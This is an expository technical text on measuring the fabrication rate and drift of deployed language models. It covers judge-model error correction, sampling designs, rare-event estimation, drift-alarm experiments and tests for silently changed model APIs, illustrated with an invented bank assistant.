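Detecting a change takes more data than estimating a level. To compare two periods with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₂ − p₁)²

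The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting the change, at 80%. Detecting a rise in the fabrication rate from 3% to 4% requires about 5,300 answers in each period.

| Answers checked in each period | Smallest rise from 3% detected with 80% power | Staff time per period |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | to 7.4% | 33 hours |
| 1,000 | to 5.5% | 83 hours |
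| 2,000 | to 4.7% | 167 hours |
| 5,300 | to 4.0% | 442 hours |

At 400 answers a week, the bank would need 13 weeks to collect 5,300. If the rate had risen to 4% at the start, about 13,000 additional fabricated answers would have reached customers before the bank could expect to confirm the rise. Comparing single weeks would be faster, but it would detect the rise only about 12% of the time. Even if the true rate stayed at 3%, it would be quite normal to find 9 fabrications one week and 16 the next, an apparent increase from 2.25% to 4%. Repeating the comparison every week also adds false alarms, as repeated testing does with drift statistics.

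Machine labels make much larger samples affordable. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that it can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% in weekly averages. At that sensitivity, the bank would notice a rise from 3% to about 3.2%. They treat these figures as a best case, because daily fluctuations often come less from sampling than from changes in topics and inconsistent labelling, which a larger sample does not fix.

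### Correcting for a judge model's errors

A judge model could score all 100,000 of the bank's answers, which would almost eliminate sampling error. The judge's own errors would remain. Its sensitivity is the share of fabricated answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the judge would give these results:

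| True fabrication rate | Fabricated answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 3% | 2.40% | 4.85% | 7.25% |
| 6% | 4.80% | 4.70% | 9.50% |

When the true fabrication rate is 3%, two thirds of the answers the judge flags contain no fabrication. If the true rate doubles to 6%, the share of answers flagged rises by less than a third, so an alarm set to go off at a 50% increase would not go off.

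False positives matter even more when fabrications are rarer. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 0.1% and a judge that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of sound items. The measured rate is then 90% higher than the true rate, so Pinterest tunes its judge mainly to avoid false positives.

If the bank knows both error rates, it can reverse the calculation. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening, is

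true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge's 7.25%, this gives (0.0725 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for judge models, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The researchers simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, and estimated those rates from 200 human-labelled cases. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

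A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose the bank estimates the judge's error rates from 300 sound and 100 fabricated answers. The correction formula then gives a margin of about ±3.2 percentage points around the corrected 3%, even though the judge has scored every answer. If staff instead checked 400 random answers without the judge, the margin would be about ±1.7 points. The corrected margin is wider because the correction depends mainly on the judge's specificity, and a one-point error in that estimate moves the result by 1.3 points. To match the human sample, the bank would need about 1,150 labelled sound answers in addition to the 100 fabricated ones.

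Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats human checking with the same number of labels. Their condition is easier to meet when the true rate is near 50%. For a true rate of 3%, it implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed 97%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition. A small model did meet it on another, apparently easier benchmark.

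If 3% of answers are fabricated, staff would have to check about 3,300 random answers to find the 100 fabricated ones needed for the calibration. They could find them much faster among answers the judge has flagged, but the judge's sensitivity would then appear to be 100%, because the sample would exclude every fabrication it missed. Past complaints would avoid this problem, but they cover only fabrications that customers noticed.

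When the true rate is low, chance can also push the corrected rate below zero. If the bank's judge flags 4.6% of answers, the formula gives −0.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge with an estimated specificity of 96.8% and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge's rate is below 3.2%. With this rule, an indicator may stay at zero for weeks while the true rate changes.

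The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the assistant's updated model writes longer answers, and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 93%. If the true fabrication rate is still 3%, the judge's figure rises to 9.2%. The old correction turns this into 5.6%, so the bank's estimate nearly doubles.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this failure in comparisons of two models. It summarises a judge's quality as J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, and shows that a mismatch in calibration produces an error proportional to 1/J. In a test with biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's, little better than guessing. Using one calibration for both models can then reverse the result, and in the paper's data it gave a confident estimate that the better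 model was worse. In a simulation with a poor judge and a large mismatch, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one. Updating the bank's assistant also means comparing two models, so the bank should measure the judge's error rates again on the new model's answers.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and monitors the judge's error rates separately. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. When the figure rises enough to trigger an alert, the team relabels the same items and sends those that most affect the result to human experts before accepting the rise as real.

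### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge only to make them more precise. In prediction-powered inference, people check a small random sample, the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one, and

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample)

where λ is a weight, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose staff find fabrications in 3.0% of 400 answers, while the judge flags 7.75% of those same answers and 7.25% of the whole week's. The 400 happen to contain slightly more suspicious answers than the week as a whole, so the estimate should be a little below 3.0%. It is 2.5% with λ = 1 and about 2.8% with λ = 0.32. The judge's tendency to flag sound answers cancels out because it affects both of its rates equally.

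With a weight of λ = 1, the bank's judge gives a margin of about ±2.3 points, worse than the ±1.7 from human checking alone. The best weight, about 0.32, gives ±1.5 points. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method of this general type can do better. The judge's verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The bank's ρ² is 0.24, so its 400 labels are worth at most about 530.

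A judge that passed every answer would agree with the staff 97% of the time and save no labels, so such a small gain is consistent with this judge's 94.6% agreement. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain is at most twofold if the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the score of the model it assesses, as is the case here. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when strong recent models judged much weaker ones.

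Weak judges can still help if the team uses them selectively. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between two answers in only 68% of cases. The paper's method trains a classifier to predict where the model and people will agree, and uses those predictions to filter the model's verdicts.

The human-checked sample also needs to be recent. Suppose the bank keeps the labels from a week with a true rate of 3%, when the judge's figure was 4.25 points too high, and subtracts that difference from the judge's 9.5% in a later week, when the true rate is 6%. The result is 5.25%, so the indicator understates the rise. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are constant. Fresh labels each week make that assumption unnecessary, so prediction-powered inference on current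 answers seems the safer choice for a monitoring team that can do a few hundred human checks a week.

### What a random sample misses

Even if every verdict is correct, a random sample can miss the most harmful fabrications. Suppose two of the bank's 100,000 answers each week tell customers to send money to a wrong account. A weekly sample of 400 has a 0.8% chance of including at least one of them. Over a year there would be 104 such answers, and the weekly samples would have a 34% chance of including at least one.

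A faulty document can cause many identical errors. If it produces 500 wrong answers in a week, a sample of 400 will contain two of them on average and none 13% of the time. Two fabrications on top of the usual dozen won't raise an alarm, even though correcting the document would prevent all 500. The weekly rate doesn't show whether errors share a cause, so staff also need to read the fabrications and look for one.

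Clustering also makes some samples less informative than they appear. Suppose that six of the 100 conversations in the first example contain one fabricated answer and three contain two. A margin calculated from the differences between conversations is about ±2.0 points, compared with ±1.7 for 400 separate answers, so the conversations give about as much information as 280 separate answers. One way to allow for clustering is to recalculate the rate many times from random selections of whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this with scientific papers as the clusters, because several of the judged comparisons came from each paper.

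Sampling is unlikely to reveal a high error rate in a small group of users. If 0.5% of the bank's questions are in Welsh and 20% of the answers to them are wrong, 100 Welsh-speaking customers get a wrong answer each week. These errors add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, and a sample of 400 contains just two answers in Welsh on average.

The harm also depends on who relies on an answer. A wrong branch opening time may cost a customer a bus fare, while a wrong early repayment charge on a mortgage may cost thousands of pounds, yet each counts as one fabrication. If an update removes 500 opening-time errors and adds 50 repayment-charge errors, the fabrication rate falls while customers lose more money. Pinterest partly addresses this by weighting each item by its number of views, so widely seen violations count for more. The bank could weight answers by the amount of money at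 stake, if it can estimate that amount.

### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

The bank can address some of these gaps by checking more answers where fabrications are likely or would be harmful. In a stratified sample, it divides the answers into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. Suppose 10,000 of the week's answers concern high-risk subjects and 90,000 do not. Staff check 200 from each group and find 20 fabrications in the high-risk group and 4 in the other. Pooling the results gives 24 out of 400, or 6%, which is much too high an estimate of the rate for the whole service.

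To correct this, the bank divides each verdict by the answer's chance of selection:

estimated rate = Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for a fabricated answer and 0 for a sound one, and pᵢ is the chance of selection. Each high-risk answer had a 1 in 50 chance and so represents 50 answers, while each of the others represents 450. The estimate is (20 × 50 + 4 × 450) / 100,000, or 2.8%. If the selection chances are unknown, this correction is impossible. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, contains 364 messages selected because answering them requires memory. It keeps them out of every rate that describes the traffic as a whole.

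How the bank should divide its 400 checks depends on what it wants to know. With true rates of 10% and 2% in the two groups, the options compare as follows:

| Allocation | High-risk answers | Other answers | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for the high-risk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 200 | ±1.8 points | ±4.2 points |
| Proportional to traffic | 40 | 360 | ±1.6 points | ±9.3 points |
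| Neyman | 77 | 323 | ±1.5 points | ±6.7 points |

Neyman allocation assigns checks to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts, which gives the smallest margin of error for the overall rate. This requires knowing the error rates the bank is trying to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which groups outputs by the model's own confidence, therefore calls it an "oracle" allocation. In practice, a team can define its groups from information available before anyone checks the answers, such as a judge's scores, as *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) proposes.

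The benefit depends on how well the groups separate sound answers from fabricated ones. If the high-risk group had a fabrication rate of 25% and the rest 0.3%, Neyman allocation would reduce the overall margin to ±0.9 points. The benefit is small in less favourable cases. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the share of human reviews between two groups reduces the total number of reviews by at most 12.9%, even when the LLM judge predicts human ratings much better in one group than in the other.

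Risk-weighted sampling applies the same idea to individual items. Pinterest makes an item's chance of selection proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from a separate model. It adds a small constant to the score so that no item has a zero chance of selection. It then divides each view-weighted verdict by the item's chance of selection, as in the formula above. According to Dobi and colleagues, this method yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as weighting by views alone.

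In the simulation, with violations in 0.5% of items and 10,000 labels, sampling by risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more on high-risk items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a violation with a low risk score then has a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight when it is selected. The bank's equal allocation has a mild form of this problem, since a single additional fabrication among the other answers raises the estimate by 0.45 points. A deteriorating risk score did less damage in the simulation, widening the interval by up to 63% but causing almost no bias, because the formula still used the correct chances of selection.

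### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Even a well-designed sample of ordinary traffic may contain no harmful outputs if they occur once in 10,000 responses or less often. One remedy is importance sampling, which applies the reweighting idea to the model itself. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, samples its responses to a given prompt, and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is a thousandth as likely under the original. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take 10,000 responses on average to produce one harmful response.

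The method fails if the unsafe model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does produce. Most samples then contain no example of that harm, so the estimate is too low, while an occasional example gets an enormous weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in the rare event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators can collapse to zero or become biased for the rarest events.

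Someone also has to recognise the event, and when harm is this rare, most of the outputs a judge flags are likely to be false alarms. Fabrications are particularly hard to recognise, since a wrong fee looks like a correct one until someone compares it with the documents.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of test prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a larger, untested set is to produce a given harmful behaviour. It estimates this probability for each test prompt, even if the prompt has not yet produced the behaviour. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest values, after a logarithmic transformation, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have a probability of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The gap between the probability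 and certainty has shrunk by a third, from six powers of ten to four. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

They tested this on models from 2024, mostly with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of these cases. Across different sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler alternative. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a risk indicator, since with a forecast of 1% the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but has no obvious equivalent for fabrications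 that could take any form.

The extrapolation assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, that the sample is large enough to show the shape of the extreme tail, and that ten values are enough to determine the line. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the sample, and they considered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's responses. If the bank launches a new product or someone publishes a new attack, the distribution of prompts changes and the old forecast no longer applies.

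## Controlled tests of drift alarms

Statistical theory gives the false alarm rate of a drift alarm when certain assumptions hold. Controlled tests check how alarms behave on real data. Researchers either change the data themselves or choose an event with a known date, so they know whether and when the data changed and can count false alarms and missed changes. Only some researchers also measured whether the change made a model less accurate, which is what matters for a risk indicator.

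### False alarms in continuous monitoring

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with Adult Income, a public data set of about 30,000 census records with 14 features, including age. Each day's batch contained 50 to 500 records drawn at random from the reference data, so any alarm was false. In a second experiment, Singh created drift by gradually shifting the age feature over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years.

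The five detectors were the population stability index (with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy, least-squares density difference and adversarial validation. Maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference both measure the distance between two whole distributions. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell current records from reference records and raises an alarm if the classifier's area under the curve (AUC) reaches 0.6. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

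| Detector | False alarm days in 30 (batches of 50) | False alarm days in 30 (batches of 100) | False alarm days in 30 (batches of 200) | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
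| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

The figures are averages over five runs, and the detection rates are for batches of 200. Maximum mean discrepancy had almost no false alarms, but it missed a 20-year shift in age. Singh attributes this miss to the default kernel settings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best overall. It detected the largest shift in two days on average and the smallest in just over seven.

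The stability index raised too many false alarms to be useful with small batches. Singh observed them on 97% of days with 100 records a day and on 12 days out of 30 with 150, and they stopped only at 300. Sampling noise explains just part of this, because the formula for the index's noise implies alarms on roughly a quarter of days with 100 records, even if each of the 14 features can trigger one. Features with rare values may account for the rest, since a bin that is empty by chance in a small batch can add a lot to the index. The limit of about 200 records is therefore specific to this data set and threshold. A monitoring team can find its own limit by drawing repeated batches of different sizes from its baseline and counting the alarms.

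Singh also tested a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, and concluded that it greatly reduces false alarms but makes the detectors less sensitive. The detailed results don't support this. The false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for every test and batch size, and Singh gives no detection rates with the correction. Singh also misstates the corrected threshold as 0.7%, when 5% divided by 14 is about 0.36%. Over 1,500 simulated days, maximum mean discrepancy raised nine false alarms. A 5% threshold should produce about 75 and a 0.7% threshold about ten, so the results labelled as uncorrected may come from the stricter threshold.

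In a simple case, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift in one feature. Applying the correction by dividing the level by 14 reduces that chance to about 46%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 80% more records. A service with plenty of traffic can collect these, but a small one has to choose between more false alarms and more missed changes.

Singh did not train a model to predict income from the records, so the experiment cannot show whether a shift in age would have caused more errors. The detection rates may therefore include drift that would have been harmless.

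### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tracked a model's accuracy alongside the drift alarms. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that detects 14 findings such as pneumonia. A program extracted the correct findings from the radiologists' reports.

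The researchers compared three drift alarms that need no labels. The first used the images, each reduced to 512 numbers. The second used the model's 14 output scores, and the third used both. All three tested for drift using maximum mean discrepancy at the 5% significance level, without correcting for repeated tests.

Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural case of drift, comparing samples of 500 images from periods about a month apart. The combined alarm detected the start and end of the first wave, with some delay, while the model's AUC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

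Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by replacing 5% to 50% of a sample with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the combined alarm, but for patients aged 65 or over it took an extra 30%. They could not explain the difference, and they warn that such alarms may overlook changes that affect particular groups. The alarm detected an extra 40% of male patients with 4,000 images, but with 500 it missed even an extra 50%. COVID-19 triggered an alarm with 500 images, so it presumably changed the data much more. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

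Kore and colleagues conclude that stable accuracy is poor evidence that the inputs have not changed. For a risk indicator, it matters more whether changed inputs are evidence of worse accuracy, and in these experiments they mostly were not. If the accuracy figures are right, the COVID-19 alarm was a false alarm under the definition of harmful shift, even though the drift was real and obvious to radiologists.

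There are reasons to doubt those figures, however. An average can hide changes in the scores it combines. When the researchers added patients from one hospital site, the aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for some findings changed more. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the average could not show how often the model missed it. The program that produced the labels might also have made different errors once the reports changed.

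Drift can also make a labelled sample unrepresentative. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month to match the proportions among its patients. Suppose the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the measured error rate is 9.2%. If the proportions among patients reverse and the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, it will still measure 9.2%, although the true rate is now 18.8%. A drift alarm on patients' sex would detect the reversal. An input alarm is therefore better evidence that the accuracy figures need rechecking than that errors have increased.

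### Adding a judge model to the test for harmful shift

The sequential test for harmful shift ignores harmless drift, but it needs many labels. Zhang and colleagues use prediction-powered inference to reduce the number of labels needed. At each step of their experiments, the monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, which a judge model scores. The estimate from the combined data updates the lower bound on the running risk, and the alarm rule stays the same.

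This preserves the limit on false alarms however poor the judge is, as long as the weight given to the judge depends only on earlier data (here, the last 60 steps) and the bound allows for the wider range of the combined estimate. An ordinary loss lies between 0 and 1, but with a weight of 1 the combined estimate for a step can lie between −1 and 2. The wider range loosens the bound, so a judge whose verdicts have little to do with the true errors can delay the alarm.

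In the language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from public benchmarks. From step 200, Zhang and colleagues gave it harder questions that a larger model had answered wrongly. The running risk exceeded the tolerated level at step 280. The original test, which uses only verified labels, raised its alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered version at about step 500. The alarm came earlier with better judges, at step 509 on average with the weakest of five and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The delay after step 280 was therefore about 250 steps with the original test and 170 with the strongest judge.

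The clearest comparison with a label-free monitor comes from an experiment in which the researchers gradually added noise to images. The risk exceeded the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered alarm came at about step 760 and the original one at about step 800, while the unsupervised, label-free monitor raised no alarm in the whole period.

Even the fastest of these alarms came well after the errors had begun, and the delays would probably be longer in deployed systems. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would require more evidence. The injected change was also severe, because Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the model could not answer. A rise in the fabrication rate from 3% to 4% would take much longer to confirm.

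### Probe prompts and the 2023 study of ChatGPT

When organisations use a language model over the internet, the supplier can change the model without telling them. They can check for changes by sending the same prompts, known as probes, at regular intervals. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the responses beyond random variation must come from the system rather than its users.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. At first the researchers tested arithmetic by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, a drop that Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

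All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that the model had lost ability.

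Chen and colleagues then published a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the March version still identified 97.6% of the primes, it must also have identified about 70% of the composites, so it was not simply calling every number prime. The disagreement probably arose because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5, while the critics excluded every number with a factor below 30. A team that uses probes as an indicator therefore needs questions with different correct answers and a range of difficulty, or it may mistake a change in which answer the model favours for a large drop in accuracy.

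Tracking answer length would have revealed the change without any labels. GPT-4's average answer to these questions shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version skipped the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt requested. But GPT-3.5's answers grew about 22% longer, and its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. An alarm sensitive to both changes in length would have gone off for GPT-3.5's improvement as well as GPT-4's decline.

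The harm can also depend on how people use the answers. In June, GPT-4 was more likely to surround its code with other text, which Chen and colleagues counted as a failure because the output no longer ran without editing. A programmer reading the answer might welcome an explanation, but an application that runs the output automatically would break.

### Tests for a silently changed model

Later methods test whether the distribution of responses has changed, without judging whether the responses are correct. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies maximum mean discrepancy to responses from the service and from a trusted reference, measuring the difference between two responses by how many characters must be replaced to turn one into the other. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of texts written to fixed prompts, using 2,000 fictional reviews from each model.

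The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a local copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester ranks the service's response against responses from the local copy, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking model outputs. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest supplier cannot easily recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

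Long responses make frequent testing expensive. To reduce this cost, the test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) requests only one token (a word or part of a word) and records the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible choices. It compares the average logarithms of these probabilities over time and can detect a single step of further training. According to the paper, it costs a thousandth as much as existing methods. But only some services reveal these probabilities.

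Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this limitation by using prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, as low as possible. The model should then always choose the highest-scoring token, but with a near tie, rounding and variations in the computer hardware make it alternate between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The procedure works as follows:

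1. The tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps five that produce different first tokens.
2. The tester sends each of these prompts 50 times and records how often each token appears. This is the baseline.
3. At every later check, the tester sends each prompt three times and calculates half the sum of the absolute differences between the baseline shares and the current ones.
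4. The average of this distance over the five prompts is the indicator.

Suppose the baseline responses to one prompt are half "red" and half "blue", and the changed model always answers "red". The distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. A single prompt would be unreliable, because an unchanged model gives three identical responses 25% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine small open models, which they altered by training them further, removing parts or adding noise. With hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year, the method had an AUC of 0.90 for telling changed from unchanged models. At the same cost, the best alternative that also used only the responses had an AUC of 0.61. For the smallest change, one training step on a single example, the new method's AUC was 0.87.

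They then checked 53 commercial services every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One was confirmed by the public log of Together AI, a company that hosts models, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven changes were unconfirmed, though two may have been similar substitutions, so anywhere from one to all eight of the alarms could have been correct. The researchers did not measure whether any of the changes made the answers worse.

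*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler probes to check resellers of model access. The tester repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the frequencies help identify the model. The tester compares the frequencies for each probe with those of the genuine model and combines the results into one p-value, using a method that gives heavy weight to a single strong difference. With five probes and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates in trials that substituted each of 16 models for each of the others. An audit cost at most about five US cents for the models in the cost analysis.

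Miao and colleagues also found that changes to a service's settings can trigger the alarm even when the model is the same, and that the effect varies between models. The test alone cannot show whether the cause is a different model, a hidden instruction or an added search tool. Any of these could affect the invented bank's customers, so the distinction hardly matters to the bank until it looks for the cause.

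A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues cite problems at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, degraded responses to 16% of requests to one model. Suppose a model answers "red" 50% of the time, and 16% of requests go to a faulty version that always answers "red". The share of "red" would rise to 58%, a distance of 0.08. Chauvin and colleagues looked for distances above 0.5 in the live test, so they would miss this fault.

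The most sensitive tests also react to harmless updates, so an alarm is mainly a reason to test the assistant's answers. The bank could keep 1,000 customer questions with verified answers and put them to the assistant whenever an alarm goes off. It would have to keep those answers up to date, because if the overdraft fee rises and nobody corrects the stored answer, the test will count the old fee as correct.

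### Injected drift and drift in service

The design of an experiment largely determines how often drift and harm occur together. Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, tested two alarms on models that locate devices or recognise faulty radio links. The alarms reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 for locating devices and 0.80 to 1.00 for recognising faulty links. The F1 score combines missed changes and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. But the drift came from new classes, such as new locations, and a model cannot correctly name a class missing from its training data. An alarm that detected the new data was therefore bound to coincide with errors. Zhang and colleagues likewise injected questions that their model could not answer.

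Controlled tests cannot show what share of ordinary drift is harmful, and an alarm's positive predictive value depends on that share. Suppose the bank's traffic drifts noticeably on 60 days a year, and an alarm goes off on 90% of those days and never on the others, for a total of 54 alarms. About 75% of the alarms will correspond to a real problem if errors increase on 45 of the 60 days, but only about 10% will if errors increase on six, even though the alarm detects drift equally well in both cases.

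Drift-free periods in these tests also vary less than real traffic, so false alarm rates are likely to be higher in service. Singh drew every drift-free batch at random from the same records, whereas real traffic changes with weekends, holidays and advertising campaigns. Most experiments introduce one change at a time, but real changes may overlap, for example when a bank launches a product in the same week that its supplier updates the model.

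In an experiment, researchers can measure an alarm's delay from the moment they introduced the change. A gradual change during deployment, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, has no obvious starting point, so the delay is hard to define. The drift caused by COVID-19 was natural, but it was sudden and easy to date, unlike most changes in ordinary operation.

Most of the injected changes also altered the inputs, which label-free alarms can detect. But when a bank raises its overdraft fee, customers may keep asking the same questions and getting the same answers, even though the answers about the fee are now wrong. A label-free alarm could miss this change even if it detected every change in these experiments.

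## Controlled tests of confidence as a warning sign

A drift alarm compares a batch of cases with a baseline, but each output has its own confidence score, so a low score can mark an answer as doubtful before anyone acts on it. The low-confidence indicator counts such answers. It can warn of harm only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones, and still do so after conditions change. Researchers have tested both requirements, with better results for the first.

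### Where confidence scores come from

A classifier, such as a model that sorts payments into fraudulent and genuine ones, gives each class a probability. The highest probability is its confidence score.

A language model assigns a probability to each token it produces, and multiplying these gives the probability of the exact answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities corrects for length. The score still depends on wording as well as content, because a model that gives only one fee as its answer may split the probability among several ways of phrasing it.

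Not every supplier reveals token probabilities. A second, open model can score the text instead, but the result then measures the second model's uncertainty, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Another option, which works with any model, is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. However, the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer and may depend on the prompt's wording.

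A team can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. To do so, the team has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

### Semantic entropy with ten answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of disagreement that ignores wording. It works as follows:

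1. The team samples several answers to the same question, usually ten in the paper's experiments.
2. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. If they do, they go into the same group.
3. The team calculates the share pᵢ of answers in each group, and then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Suppose a customer asks the invented bank's assistant what a replacement card costs, and ten sampled answers fall into three groups:

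| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p × ln(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs £5 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| It costs £10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| It is free | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. A measure that treated every wording as a different answer could reach 2.30 even if all ten gave the same fee.

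This is the simpler, "discrete" version of the method. The standard version weights answers by their token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

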